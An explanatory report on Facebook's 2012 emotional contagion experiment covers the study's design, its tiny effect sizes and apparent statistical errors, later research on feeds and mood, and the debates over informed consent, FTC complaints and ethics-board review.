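# Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion experiment and the debate over informed consent

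## What Facebook changed, measured and found

In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 of its users without telling them. For one week it hid some of the emotional posts that these users' friends had written, and measured the words the users then wrote themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in June 2014. They concluded that emotions pass from one person to another through the site, a process psychologists call emotional contagion. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University when the experiment ran. Within weeks, a public dispute broke out over whether anyone may experiment on people in this way without asking them. In July the journal's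 editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, conceded in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that it was a fair question.

News Feed is Facebook's main page, on which an algorithm selects and orders friends' posts. It leaves most of them out, since Facebook said in 2013 that an average of 1,500 items could appear in a user's feed at any one time (Robinson Meyer, 2014, *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*). Web companies test changes to such products with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions, usually run without telling users. University researchers, however, normally need informed consent, which means that people voluntarily agree to take part after learning what the research involves and that they may refuse. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people at a US institution before it begins,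 decides whether the consent arrangements are adequate. Its standards come from the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, which applies to research that participating agencies conduct or fund and to institutions that have agreed to apply it more widely. Most of the controversy over the Facebook experiment arose because it was run as an A/B test but published as psychology research.

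### The design

Kramer and colleagues describe two experiments that ran in parallel from January 11 to 18, 2012. Facebook randomly selected participants by user ID from people who viewed the site in English. One experiment reduced the number of positive posts shown, and the other reduced the number of negative posts.

A program called LIWC2007 (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorted the posts by counting how many of their words appeared on set lists, including one of positive words and one of negative words. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. The program ran automatically and no researcher read any text. Immediately after explaining this, the researchers wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, a claim that has been much disputed.

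Each time a user in a treatment group loaded News Feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's ID, of being left out of that viewing. A hidden post stayed on the friend's own page and might appear in the feed on an earlier or later viewing. Direct messages were unaffected. Facebook added nothing to anyone's feed, as the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2014) stressed in *In defense of Facebook*, so any negative posts a user saw came from friends. It is unclear how much was typically removed. Galen Panger, a critic of the study then at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that the paper never reported the average share of posts removed.

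Hiding posts has a side effect: the feed gets shorter, and a shorter feed might change what people write whatever the posts contain. So each experiment had its own control group, whose members lost a similar proportion of posts at random. One shared control group would not have worked, because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Take a user who lost 10% of positive posts. That is 10% of 46.8%, or 4.68% of the whole feed, and the right comparison is with someone who lost 4.68% of posts at random. For a user who lost 10% of negative posts, the matching figure is 10% of 22.4%, or 2.24%. (Yarkoni's phrase for the control condition, "unmodified", is therefore a slip. Facebook removed posts in all four groups.)

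About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week, which gave usable data on about 620,000 of the 689,003 people. The rest presumably wrote nothing. Those who posted wrote over 3 million posts containing 122 million words, or roughly 200 words each. The researchers calculated the percentages of positive and negative words for each person. The groups had not differed on these measures in the week before the experiment.

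### What the users then wrote

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote a smaller share of positive words and a larger share of negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The table gives all four changes in percentage points of all words written. The t value is the change relative to its statistical uncertainty, and P is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the treatment did nothing. Cohen's d is the change relative to the ordinary spread between people, measured in standard deviations.

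| Posts reduced | Words measured | Change | t | P, as printed | d, as printed | d, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | < 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

These effects are very small. A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in 1,000. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect in the study amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. In Yarkoni's comparison, a treatment that affected height with d = 0.02 would make American men about a twentieth of an inch taller.

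The last column of the table is calculated for this report from the printed t values and is not a published correction. For two groups of equal size, d is approximately 2t/√df, where df (the degrees of freedom) is here close to the number of people compared, about 310,000 in each experiment. For the rise in negative words this gives 2 × 2.71 / 557, or about 0.01, but the printed value is 0.001. The conversion is approximate because Kramer and colleagues ran weighted regressions, in which people who stood to lose more posts counted for more. But it reproduces the other three printed values almost exactly, so 0.001 looks like it has an extra zero. Kramer and colleagues based part of their discussion on the 0.001 figure, and journalists and bloggers repeated it as the study's smallest effect.

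One of the P values also looks wrong. In a sample this large, t = 2.19 corresponds to a P of about 0.03, but the paper gives it as "less than 0.003". The evidence that seeing fewer negative posts led people to use more positive words is therefore much weaker than a reader of the paper would suppose.

Users also wrote less. People who saw fewer positive posts produced 96.7% as many words as their controls, and people who saw fewer negative posts produced 99.7% as many. Oddly, the larger drop has the smaller test statistic (z = −4.78 against −7.219), and Kramer and colleagues do not explain why. They analysed percentages of emotional words because raw counts would have fallen even if emotional tone had not changed. In practical terms, the 3.3% drop among people who saw fewer positive posts is the study's largest effect, at 33 words in every 1,000, compared with a shift in emotional tone of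 one word in 1,000. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and the drop is fairly clear evidence that they are.

### From words to moods

The researchers wrote that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they measured only words, and inferring moods from words requires an argument.

Part of the problem is the word-counting software, LIWC. John Grohol, the founder of the website Psych Central, whose criticism Robinson Meyer reported, said that LIWC scores "I am not happy" as both positive and negative because it counts "happy" as a positive word and "not" as a negative one. The software also counts a sarcastic "great" as positive. Grohol added that it suits novels and essays better than status updates a sentence or two long.

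This objection is good but limited. The program misread posts in the treatment and control groups alike, and such errors tend to obscure a difference between groups rather than create one. The misreadings therefore do not account for the result, but they do cast doubt on what it means.

Later research casts doubt on whether the emotion words counted in the Facebook study show how users felt. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, used four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. Those reports neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotion words the same people used on Facebook, although human judges' ratings of the posts consistently predicted how the writers felt. Kross and colleagues also simulated much larger samples, which might have supported the Facebook study's method.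 Significant relationships between words and feelings appeared as the number of observations grew, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction. Kramer had some earlier evidence in favour of the method. Panger notes that in work from 2010, Kramer had correlated LIWC scores with answers to a questionnaire on life satisfaction. However, that analysis used an average of 244 status updates per person, compared with about five in the 2012 experiment.

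Even if the word counts were perfect, people might change what they write without any change in how they feel. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer, in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, suggested that users conform to unspoken norms about how much bragging and complaining is acceptable. Someone who is already unhappy may feel freer to complain when the feed is less cheerful. Yarkoni imagined a user who logs in to post about a wonderful day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has died, and decides not to post. That user might be no sadder than before. The effects were so small that very few such decisions could produce the whole result.

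Kramer and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. Their main reply was that mimicry alone cannot explain the cross-emotional effects. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words as well as fewer negative ones, even though Facebook had not added any positive posts for them to copy. The researchers also reasoned that if users were reacting to the news in a post rather than its emotion, bad news should have had a stronger effect than good news. But removing positive posts and removing negative posts had effects of about the same size (P = 0.72 for the difference).

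Panger found a flaw in the argument about mimicry. Hiding positive posts changes the mix of those that remain. If no post counts as both positive and negative, as Panger assumes, 100 posts contain 46.8 positive, 22.4 negative and 30.8 neutral ones. Hiding half of the positive posts leaves 76.6 posts, and the negative share rises from 22.4% to 29.2%. In the control group, where posts disappear at random, that share stays about the same. A user who only copies the general tone of the feed will therefore write more negative words when positive posts are hidden. The assumption is not quite true, since some posts did count as both, and with enough of them the negative share could even fall. Kramer told Panger by email in 2015 that he did not know how many there were.

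The evidence that users' moods changed is therefore weak. It depends on the cross-emotional effects, which mimicry can apparently also produce and which are the two statistically weakest results in the table. The argument about bad news does not rule out mimicry, since matching the tone of one's friends is not a reaction to news. Emotional contagion may well have occurred, but the experiment could not distinguish it from users politely matching their friends' tone.

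The researchers also defended the small size of the effects. They wrote that their treatment was mild and that people's emotional expression is hard to shift because so much else in a day affects it. They added that Facebook was so large that, in early 2013, even an effect of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day. The arithmetic may be right, but it counts expressions, and it is still unclear how well those reflect moods. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *If you do an experiment with 700,000 participants*, also warned that an effect of +0.02 in one place and time could easily be −0.02 in another. Two recent trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor suggest how fragile such effects may be. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, followed 100,000 users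 in each. In the stronger trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but users went on writing as much as before, and as offensively. However, the trials could reliably detect effects only down to d = 0.02, so they could have missed effects as small as Facebook's smaller ones.

### The theory that good news hurts

Kramer confirmed after publication that he and his colleagues had wanted to test whether the cheerful, self-promoting posts typical of Facebook make readers envious and resentful, as some earlier research had suggested. Michelle Meyer cites German researchers who called this "the self-promotion-envy spiral". Critics often said that the study had set out to make people sad, but if this theory was right, hiding positive posts should have made users feel better. Little good evidence existed at the time. *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*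 (2013) cites a review of all 412 academic publications on Facebook from January 2005 to January 2012, none of which had examined how using the site affects well-being over time.

Kramer and colleagues took their results as evidence against the envy theory, since people who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively themselves. But an envious reader can still write cheerful posts, and envy might even be a reason to write them. Panger concluded that the experiment does nothing to relieve the concerns about well-being that prompted it.

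### Asking people how they feel

Hancock later helped run an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in which 1,256 consenting participants reported their emotions. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move politically hostile posts up or down in participants' feeds, and placed short surveys among the posts. Participants who saw less hostility rated their anger 5.05 points lower and their sadness 3.68 points lower on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more reported increases of similar size. Calm and excitement did not change, and the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment ended. The order of posts in a feed can therefore affect the emotions people report, at least briefly, though partisan hostility is much stronger material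 than a post with one negative word.

The largest study of the broader question, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. The researchers paid volunteers to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with volunteers who left for only the first of those weeks. An index of self-reported happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. According to the working paper on the same experiments (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users took part, and the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Averaged over both platforms and all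 three emotions, the improvement was equivalent to about 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The 0.060 effect of deactivation cannot be compared directly with the 0.02 effect in the 2014 paper. The first is in standard deviations of a survey index and the second in standard deviations of word use, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The treatments also differed. Deactivation took away friends, news, advertising and habit together for an extra five weeks, and people spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps. The participants were volunteers in a tense election season who knew they were in a study, and fewer than 1% of the people invited by Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended up in it. Still, if five more weeks without Facebook changed reported emotions by only 0.060 standard deviations on average, it would be surprising if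 one week with some posts missing had changed them much. Such an average is little guide to the effect on users who were already doing badly.

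## The public reaction and the claim that users had consented

PNAS published the paper online on June 2, 2014, and Cornell announced it in a press release on June 10. Kirka and Liedtke noted that the backlash began only in the last days of June, after people on other social media sites and essayists in The New York Times and The Atlantic questioned the ethics of the experiment. Goel (2014) reported in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* that by June 29 Facebook was arguing that its 1.28 billion monthly users had given blanket consent to its research as a condition of using the site. Around the same time, the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered on Twitter whether the experiment had killed anyone.

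### Facebook's apologies

Kramer described the research in a Facebook post on June 29, which others circulated as *Facebook's Mood Study*. Facebook confirmed that the post was its own statement, according to The Laboratorium (2014), law professor James Grimmelmann's blog. Kramer wrote that the researchers wanted to test the envy theory and were also concerned that friends' negative posts might drive people away from Facebook. He admitted that the paper had not stated these motives clearly.

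Kramer described the treatment as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content" for about 0.04% of users. Both claims are doubtful. The experiment's 689,003 users were nearly 0.09% of the roughly 800 million on Facebook at the time, so his figure seems correct only if he left out the control groups. As for the "small percentage", if users were spread evenly over the 10% to 90% range of removal rates, which Facebook never confirmed, the average person in the group that lost positive posts missed half of them on any one viewing, or about 23% of the feed.

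He then apologised for "the way the paper described the research and any anxiety it caused", and conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety. He did not apologise for running the experiment without asking people, and the post does not mention consent.

Facebook's later statements also did not address whether it should have asked for consent. On July 2 its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that the study "was poorly communicated" and apologised for the communication (Fortune, 2014). In October the chief technology officer went further, writing in *Research at Facebook* that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and had the study reviewed by a wider and more senior group (Schroepfer, 2014). He announced extra internal review for research on deeply personal matters such as emotions, but did not say that Facebook should have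 asked its users or would ask them in future.

### What people objected to

According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, researchers and journalists were outraged mainly because participants had not consented to anything beyond the terms of service and the study had no meaningful outside review. The wider public had other complaints as well. For *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) sorted 2,790 comments on 20 news articles from American and British outlets into themes.

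Some commenters objected to any experiment on a site they used to keep up with family and friends. Others had not realised that an algorithm chose which posts they saw, so they learned about the filter and the experiment at the same time and were upset about both. They worried about missing a friend's good news or call for help, and about what the experiment might do to someone close to suicide. A more scornful group, many of whom did not use Facebook, thought users should have expected nothing better. Some commenters saw no problem, since companies run A/B tests all the time.

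Few commenters on any side gave weight to the benefits of the research, which an ethics board would normally balance against the harms. Many wanted to know whether their own feeds had been altered but had no way of finding out.

This method includes people who would never answer a researcher's questionnaire, which matters when the subject is dislike of research. However, it cannot show how common each view was. Hallinan and colleagues did not report how many comments fell under each theme, and 850 of the 2,790 comments came from a single article. They also cite a Guardian reader poll in which 84% of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. The poll has a similar weakness, because its respondents were readers who chose to take part in the middle of a scandal.

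Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) measured the reaction more carefully in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*. From July 2 to 4, they surveyed 3,539 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read short descriptions of five experiments, one based on Facebook's. For each experiment, they said whether they would want someone they cared about to be included and whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed.

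Of the 1,437 respondents who had already heard of Facebook's study, 57% said they would not want someone they cared about to be included. Among the 2,102 who had not heard of it, 32% said the same. These figures combine responses to ten versions of the description, most of which changed some detail to see whether it mattered. For the version that matched the real experiment, the figures were 54% and 35%.

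The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret. News coverage may have swayed those who had followed the story, but they may also have known that nobody had consented, which the survey didn't mention. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo omitted consent from every description because they wanted to compare reactions to the manipulations themselves. The informed group probably did not simply dislike research, since they were at most slightly more critical of the other experiments.

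Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey does not measure how many people objected to the lack of consent, and they acknowledge that mentioning it might have produced more disapproval. The survey is better evidence of what people thought of the manipulation. Among people new to the story, opposition to including a loved one in the experiment fell from 35% to 20% when Facebook was described as adding positive posts instead of removing posts. This was the only one of the nine altered versions that differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple tests. The same people were somewhat more worried by two other experiments than by Facebook's, although university boards had approved both. In one of them, researchers tricked students into revealing their passwords.

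### The argument in the paper

PNAS required authors to state that they had obtained informed consent from all participants, as The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) records. That probably explains why the paper makes the claim at all. Kramer and colleagues made it in two sentences, which contain this argument:

1. Software sorted the posts, so no researcher read any text.
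2. The study was therefore consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy.
3. All users accept that policy before they create an account.
4. All users therefore gave informed consent to the research.

The first premise, that no researcher read users' posts, addresses concerns about privacy but has no bearing on whether users agreed to take part in an experiment. Facebook's software could have hidden every post by a user's closest friends for a year without a researcher reading any of them.

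The second step, from consistency with the policy to consent, is weak for another reason. An activity can be consistent with a policy just because the policy does not cover it. To establish consent, Kramer and colleagues needed to show that the policy authorised the experiment, but they cited no wording that did.

The claim that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up is also doubtful. The version in force during the experiment, in January 2012, dated from September 23, 2011. Anyone who joined before then had accepted an earlier version on signing up, though Facebook may have treated their continued use of the site as acceptance of the new one.

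### What users had agreed to

The experiment needed users' permission to use their data, to change what they saw, and to make them research subjects. A person can grant one of these permissions without granting the others. For example, a patient who lets a hospital study her records has not agreed to try a new drug.

Facebook's claim of consent is strongest for its use of people's data. Under the September 2011 policy, which the privacy group EPIC quotes in *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, users allowed Facebook to use their information "in connection with the services and features we provide". The policy gave examples such as keeping the site safe, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends, and it also covered "innovative features and services we develop in the future". That permission arguably includes counting the emotional words in users' posts to learn how News Feed affects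 them.

Facebook's position on the second permission also has some support. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, cite the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie's point that the terms of service and data policy already covered News Feed's ordinary filtering. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the Facebook study for PNAS, understood from the researchers that Cornell's board had reasoned similarly.

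But people who accept a filter accept it for a purpose. Facebook told users that News Feed showed them what they would find most interesting. A user who agreed to that did not obviously agree to have friends' posts left out to test whether her own writing would become more negative. Many users also did not know that News Feed was filtered.

Facebook's September 2011 policy did not contain the word "research". Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment, in a line allowing the company to use information for "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". The journalist Kashmir Hill found the change in a marked-up copy that Facebook had posted, according to Benton's summary, *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study*. IAPP's *Facebook Added Research Exception to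 User Agreement Ex-Post* notes that Hill also pointed out that people defending the study had been relying on the later wording. Kirka and Liedtke, for instance, had quoted the 2012 line as Facebook's policy without giving its date.

Facebook added a "research" clause to its user agreement four months after the experiments began, which looks bad but is not evidence of a cover-up. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reports that the change followed an audit by the Irish data protection authority.

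Facebook replied, "To suggest we conducted any corporate research without permission is complete fiction." It told Vincent that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and enhance its services, and that companies use customers' information to improve their services whether or not their privacy policies include the word "research". This is a fair defence of the first permission but not of the other two, because it covers only what Facebook did with information, not what it did to the feed or to the people reading it.

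The missing word therefore matters less than it seemed from the headlines. Even if Facebook had added it a year earlier, users would have agreed only to the use of their information for "internal operations", a phrase that poorly describes a psychology experiment published in a scientific journal.

### What informed consent would have required

The Common Rule lists what researchers must tell people before they agree to take part. It did not bind Facebook, a private company, but it gives the ordinary meaning of "informed consent" in American research, and Kramer and colleagues used that term. The table compares the rule's main requirements with the information users had in January 2012.

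| Element | What the Common Rule asks for | What Facebook's users had |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A statement that this is research, and what it is for | A general statement that Facebook used their information for its services |
| Procedures | A description of what the researchers will do | No mention of removing posts because of their emotional words |
| Risks | Any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts | Nothing |
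| Contact | Someone to answer questions about the research | Nothing |
| Freedom to refuse | A statement that taking part is voluntary and refusal carries no penalty | Nothing, and no way to opt out of the study while continuing to use News Feed |

By this standard, the claim of informed consent is clearly false. *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?*, on a Scientific American blog, points out that consent forms are also supposed to be clear to the people who sign them, but even lawyers struggle with terms of service, which companies write to protect themselves.

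The usual defence of not asking for consent is that people who know a study concerns their moods may write differently, and that asking permission for every online test would be unworkable. Hancock, the senior Cornell author, made the argument about unworkability after the controversy and proposed telling users afterwards instead, with information about the study and someone to contact. Puschmann and Bozdag describe a fuller version from the researcher Mary Gray, in which Facebook would also have shown participants the posts they had missed. These are reasons for an ethics board to waive or alter consent, which the Common Rule sometimes allows, but they do not show that users consented. The risk of spoiling the results also does not explain why Facebook told participants nothing in the more than two years between the experiment and the paper.

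Facebook acknowledged that the study might have included minors, and the paper mentions no age limit. Federal rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and a child's failure to object does not count as agreement. A 13-year-old's acceptance of a data policy falls far short of this standard. Facebook has not said how many minors took part, if any did.

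### Complaints to regulators

Since Facebook was not bound by the Common Rule, critics turned to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, and leaving out a fact can be enough.

EPIC complained to the FTC on July 3, 2014. It argued that Facebook had told users it shared their information with friends, advertisers and developers, but not that it shared it with university researchers or tested users' behaviour. The claim about sharing looks weak, because Cornell stated that Hancock had seen only results and never had access to user data. EPIC also accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 settlement in which it had promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices, but the FTC did not finalise that settlement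 until about six months after the experiment.

Senator Mark Warner wrote to the FTC on July 9, and on July 17 Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry, then both law professors at the University of Maryland, asked it to investigate. They argued that undisclosed research is itself deceptive, whether or not the company shares data, because a reasonable person would want to know about it before deciding whether to use a service. As evidence they cited the 57% in Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey. That figure is not enough on its own, because it comes from people who already knew about the controversy and were asked about the experiment including someone they cared about. They were not asked whether they would have used Facebook less if it had disclosed its research.

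Grimmelmann and Henry also called the research potentially unfair. Under FTC law, a practice is unfair, roughly, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Users could not avoid an experiment they did not know about, but injury is harder to establish. The FTC's own policy is that emotional impact does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so Grimmelmann and Henry relied on the possible risk to health. The tiny average effects do not support this argument, though they do not rule out harm to a few vulnerable people.

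The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on these complaints.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office said it would question Facebook and consult its Irish counterpart. British law required companies to tell people the purposes for which they used personal data, and the office could fine them up to £500,000. But its authority over Facebook was doubtful because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained, the company's Irish subsidiary was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada. The Irish regulator was waiting for "a comprehensive response" from Facebook that July. Neither office appears to have published a finding on the experiment.

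## Whether an ethics board had to review the study

No university ethics board approved the Facebook experiment, and the federal rules, known as the Common Rule, probably did not require one to. They required review only if the experiment was research on human subjects and the rules applied to either Facebook or Cornell. They did not apply to Facebook. Whether they applied to Cornell depended on what the university had promised the government and what its two researchers had done, and the public accounts of both have changed.

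### Research on human subjects

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Most A/B tests fall outside this definition, because companies run them to learn about their own products. *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014), a post on the Petrie-Flom Center's blog at Harvard Law School, gives the example of Google, which once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks.

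Facebook also had a commercial motive, since Kramer worried that friends' gloomy posts might drive people away. But the experiment tested a theory about people in general, and the definition does not exclude research that is useful to a company. Two academics helped to design the experiment, which is better evidence that it met the definition than its publication in a scientific journal. The definition depends on what a study was designed to do, and PNAS received the paper only in October 2013, 21 months after the experiment.

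Human subjects include living people about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention, such as manipulating their environment for research purposes. Michelle Meyer rejected the argument that, because Facebook constantly changes its filter, the experiment added no manipulation to what users already experienced. She reasoned that switching from one algorithm to another still changes the user's environment. That seems right, since a doctor who adjusts a patient's dose every month still intervenes when she changes it for a study.

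### Who the Common Rule binds

After a series of abusive experiments, Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974, and the Common Rule codifies that commission's principles (Schroeder, 2016, *Why Can't We Be Friends*). Whether the rule covers an experiment depends largely on government involvement, and risk alone is not enough to bring an experiment under it. Facebook paid for the emotional contagion experiment itself and had not agreed to follow the rule. Schroeder found no substantial legislation on consent or review for research by such companies, and proposed that every experimenter, public or private, should face some outside oversight.

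Defenders of the study thought this gap in oversight explained much of the anger. Robert Dingwall wrote in *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (Social Science Space, 2014) that the real controversy was over the "apparent lack of regulatory jurisdiction".

Cornell's press release of June 10 named the Army Research Office as one of the study's funders. Army funding would have triggered review because the Army is part of the Department of Defense, which applies the Common Rule. Robinson Meyer reported that Cornell later corrected the release to say the study had received no external funding.

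### What Cornell had promised

A university that accepts research money from a Common Rule agency must sign a Federalwide Assurance with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the rules. In this agreement, the university promises that an IRB will review its federally funded research. It can also check an optional box to extend the promise to all human subjects research in which it is engaged, whoever pays.

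Michelle Meyer wrote in June 2014 that Cornell had checked the box, and Grimmelmann and Henry assumed the same in their July letters. But Grimmelmann had relied on an outdated copy of the assurance that Cornell's board had posted on its website. On July 17 he added a correction to The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), saying he had learned that Cornell had "unchecked the box" and that its latest assurance covered only federally funded research.

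He did not say when Cornell made the change, so it is unclear which promise applied in January 2012. If it was the narrower one, the assurance did not require Cornell to review a study without federal money, and OHRP probably had no power to step in. However, Cornell never gave this as its reason for not reviewing the study. It based that decision on what its researchers had done, and as Grimmelmann pointed out, the scope of the assurance does not affect whether that reasoning is sound.

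### Whether Cornell was "engaged in research"

Even the wider promise covered only research in which Cornell was "engaged". The Common Rule does not define this term, but OHRP issued guidance on it in 2008. The guidance is not binding, although Cornell's board had adopted it as university policy, as Michelle Meyer told VentureBeat (2014). The general rule is that an institution is engaged if its employees or agents do any of the following:

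- obtain data about people by intervening or interacting with them;
- obtain identifiable private information about them;
- obtain their informed consent to the research.

On June 30, 2014, Cornell announced that its board had found Hancock "not directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had access only to results and "not to any data at any time". A later version of the statement, preserved in Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment*, changed the last phrase to "not to any individual, identifiable data at any time".

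The new wording does not rule out that Hancock saw data without names attached. Dingwall defended the academics by saying they had received only anonymised data. The change makes no difference under OHRP's guidance, because coded data do not count as identifiable if researchers cannot readily tell whose they are. But Cornell gave up the stronger assurance that its first version had offered the public.

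The claim that Facebook acted independently is harder to assess, because the people involved described the work in different ways.

| Account | The Cornell researchers | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| The published paper | Designed the research with Kramer and helped write the paper | Kramer helped design the research, carried it out and analysed the data |
| Cornell's statement of June 30 | Joined initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper | Conducted the research independently, before the Cornell researchers analysed it |
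| The authors' statement to PNAS | Not described | Conducted the experiment for internal purposes |

Some of these differences may be only in wording. Cornell could have been understating its help with the design when it referred to "initial discussions", and Kramer could have run the statistics before the others interpreted them. Cornell had described a larger role in its June 10 press release, which presented the work as a study by social scientists at Cornell, the University of California, San Francisco (where Guillory had moved by then), and Facebook. But Kramer's Facebook post suggests a smaller role for Cornell, since he wrote of "having written and designed this experiment myself".

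The paper's list of contributions probably deserves the most weight, because the authors wrote it before the outcry and PNAS required them to state who did what. If it is accurate, Cornell's description of the work as "previously conducted research by Facebook" is misleading. Michelle Meyer told VentureBeat that helping to shape a new dataset is part of the research and does not come before it. She had already called it "disingenuous" to claim that the data existed before the academics became involved.

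She still thought Cornell had reached the right result. OHRP's list does not include designing a study or writing it up, and only Kramer had intervened with users and collected their data. On her reading, Cornell was not engaged in the research even if its researchers designed every detail.

Grimmelmann and Henry rejected that conclusion in a 2014 letter to the FTC from the University of Maryland Carey School of Law. They argued that it would let a university avoid the Common Rule by handing its experiments to a company with no ethical oversight. Their example was the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners in a mock jail until the guards' cruelty ended it early. They wrote that, by Cornell's reasoning, the experiment would have been acceptable if it had been "conducted independently" by Facebook at its headquarters in nearby Menlo Park.

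To escape review in this example, Philip Zimbardo, the Stanford psychologist in charge, would have had to design the experiment and then stay away while Facebook's staff ran it. He ran the mock prison in person, which would have engaged Stanford in the research wherever the building stood. But the prisoners would have been no safer with him away, which is a damaging result for the guidance. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann later called this practice "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution outsources enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and informed consent.

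Meyer is probably right about what the guidance required, but it leaves a large gap, as Grimmelmann and Henry argue. There is no good evidence that Hancock and Guillory worked with Facebook to avoid review. Under the guidance, Cornell could still have reviewed their part in the design voluntarily. Laura Nelson, then a doctoral candidate in sociology at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that researchers who help design a study share ethical responsibility for how others collect its data.

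### The approval that never happened

Cornell's board did not approve the experiment, though many people still believe it did. The error began with Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS and gave several accounts of what the board had done.

On June 28, 2014, Fiske told The Atlantic that the authors had said their local board approved the study, apparently because Facebook manipulates News Feeds all the time. She also wrote to a Los Angeles Times reporter that PNAS "did check that they had" approval, according to emails collected by The Laboratorium. The next day, after Forbes reported that only Facebook had reviewed the study, she said that the authors' revision letter claimed Cornell approval for a "pre-existing dataset". In a later column, *A New Day for Human Subjects Research Participation*, she wrote that the board had declared the academics' "reanalysis" exempt from review.

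Approval means that an ethics board has examined a study and found its risks and consent arrangements acceptable. An exemption means that the research belongs to a category that does not need full review, such as some work on existing data. Cornell said instead that its researcher was not engaged in the research, so its board had no reason to judge whether Facebook had treated its users properly.

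The board also seems to have considered the matter only after the experiment was over, when it was too late to protect the users. Fiske presumed that the data already existed when the authors applied, and Robinson Meyer understood Cornell's statement the same way. Since the authors' revision letter is not public, it is unclear whether they described the decision wrongly or Fiske misunderstood them.

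Susan Fiske's first account spread quickly. The Atlantic originally answered whether a board had approved the experiment with "Yes, according to Susan Fiske", but later rewrote its answer. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment* preserves the original passage. Yarkoni (2014) explained in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that he had defended the study believing that a board had approved it and that the authors had merely forgotten to say so in the paper.

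### The journal's expression of concern

PNAS responded on July 3 with an expression of concern, a formal notice that questions have arisen about a paper. Verma, the editor-in-chief, conceded in it that Facebook's data collection might not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting people opt out, but he did not say that it had broken any rule.

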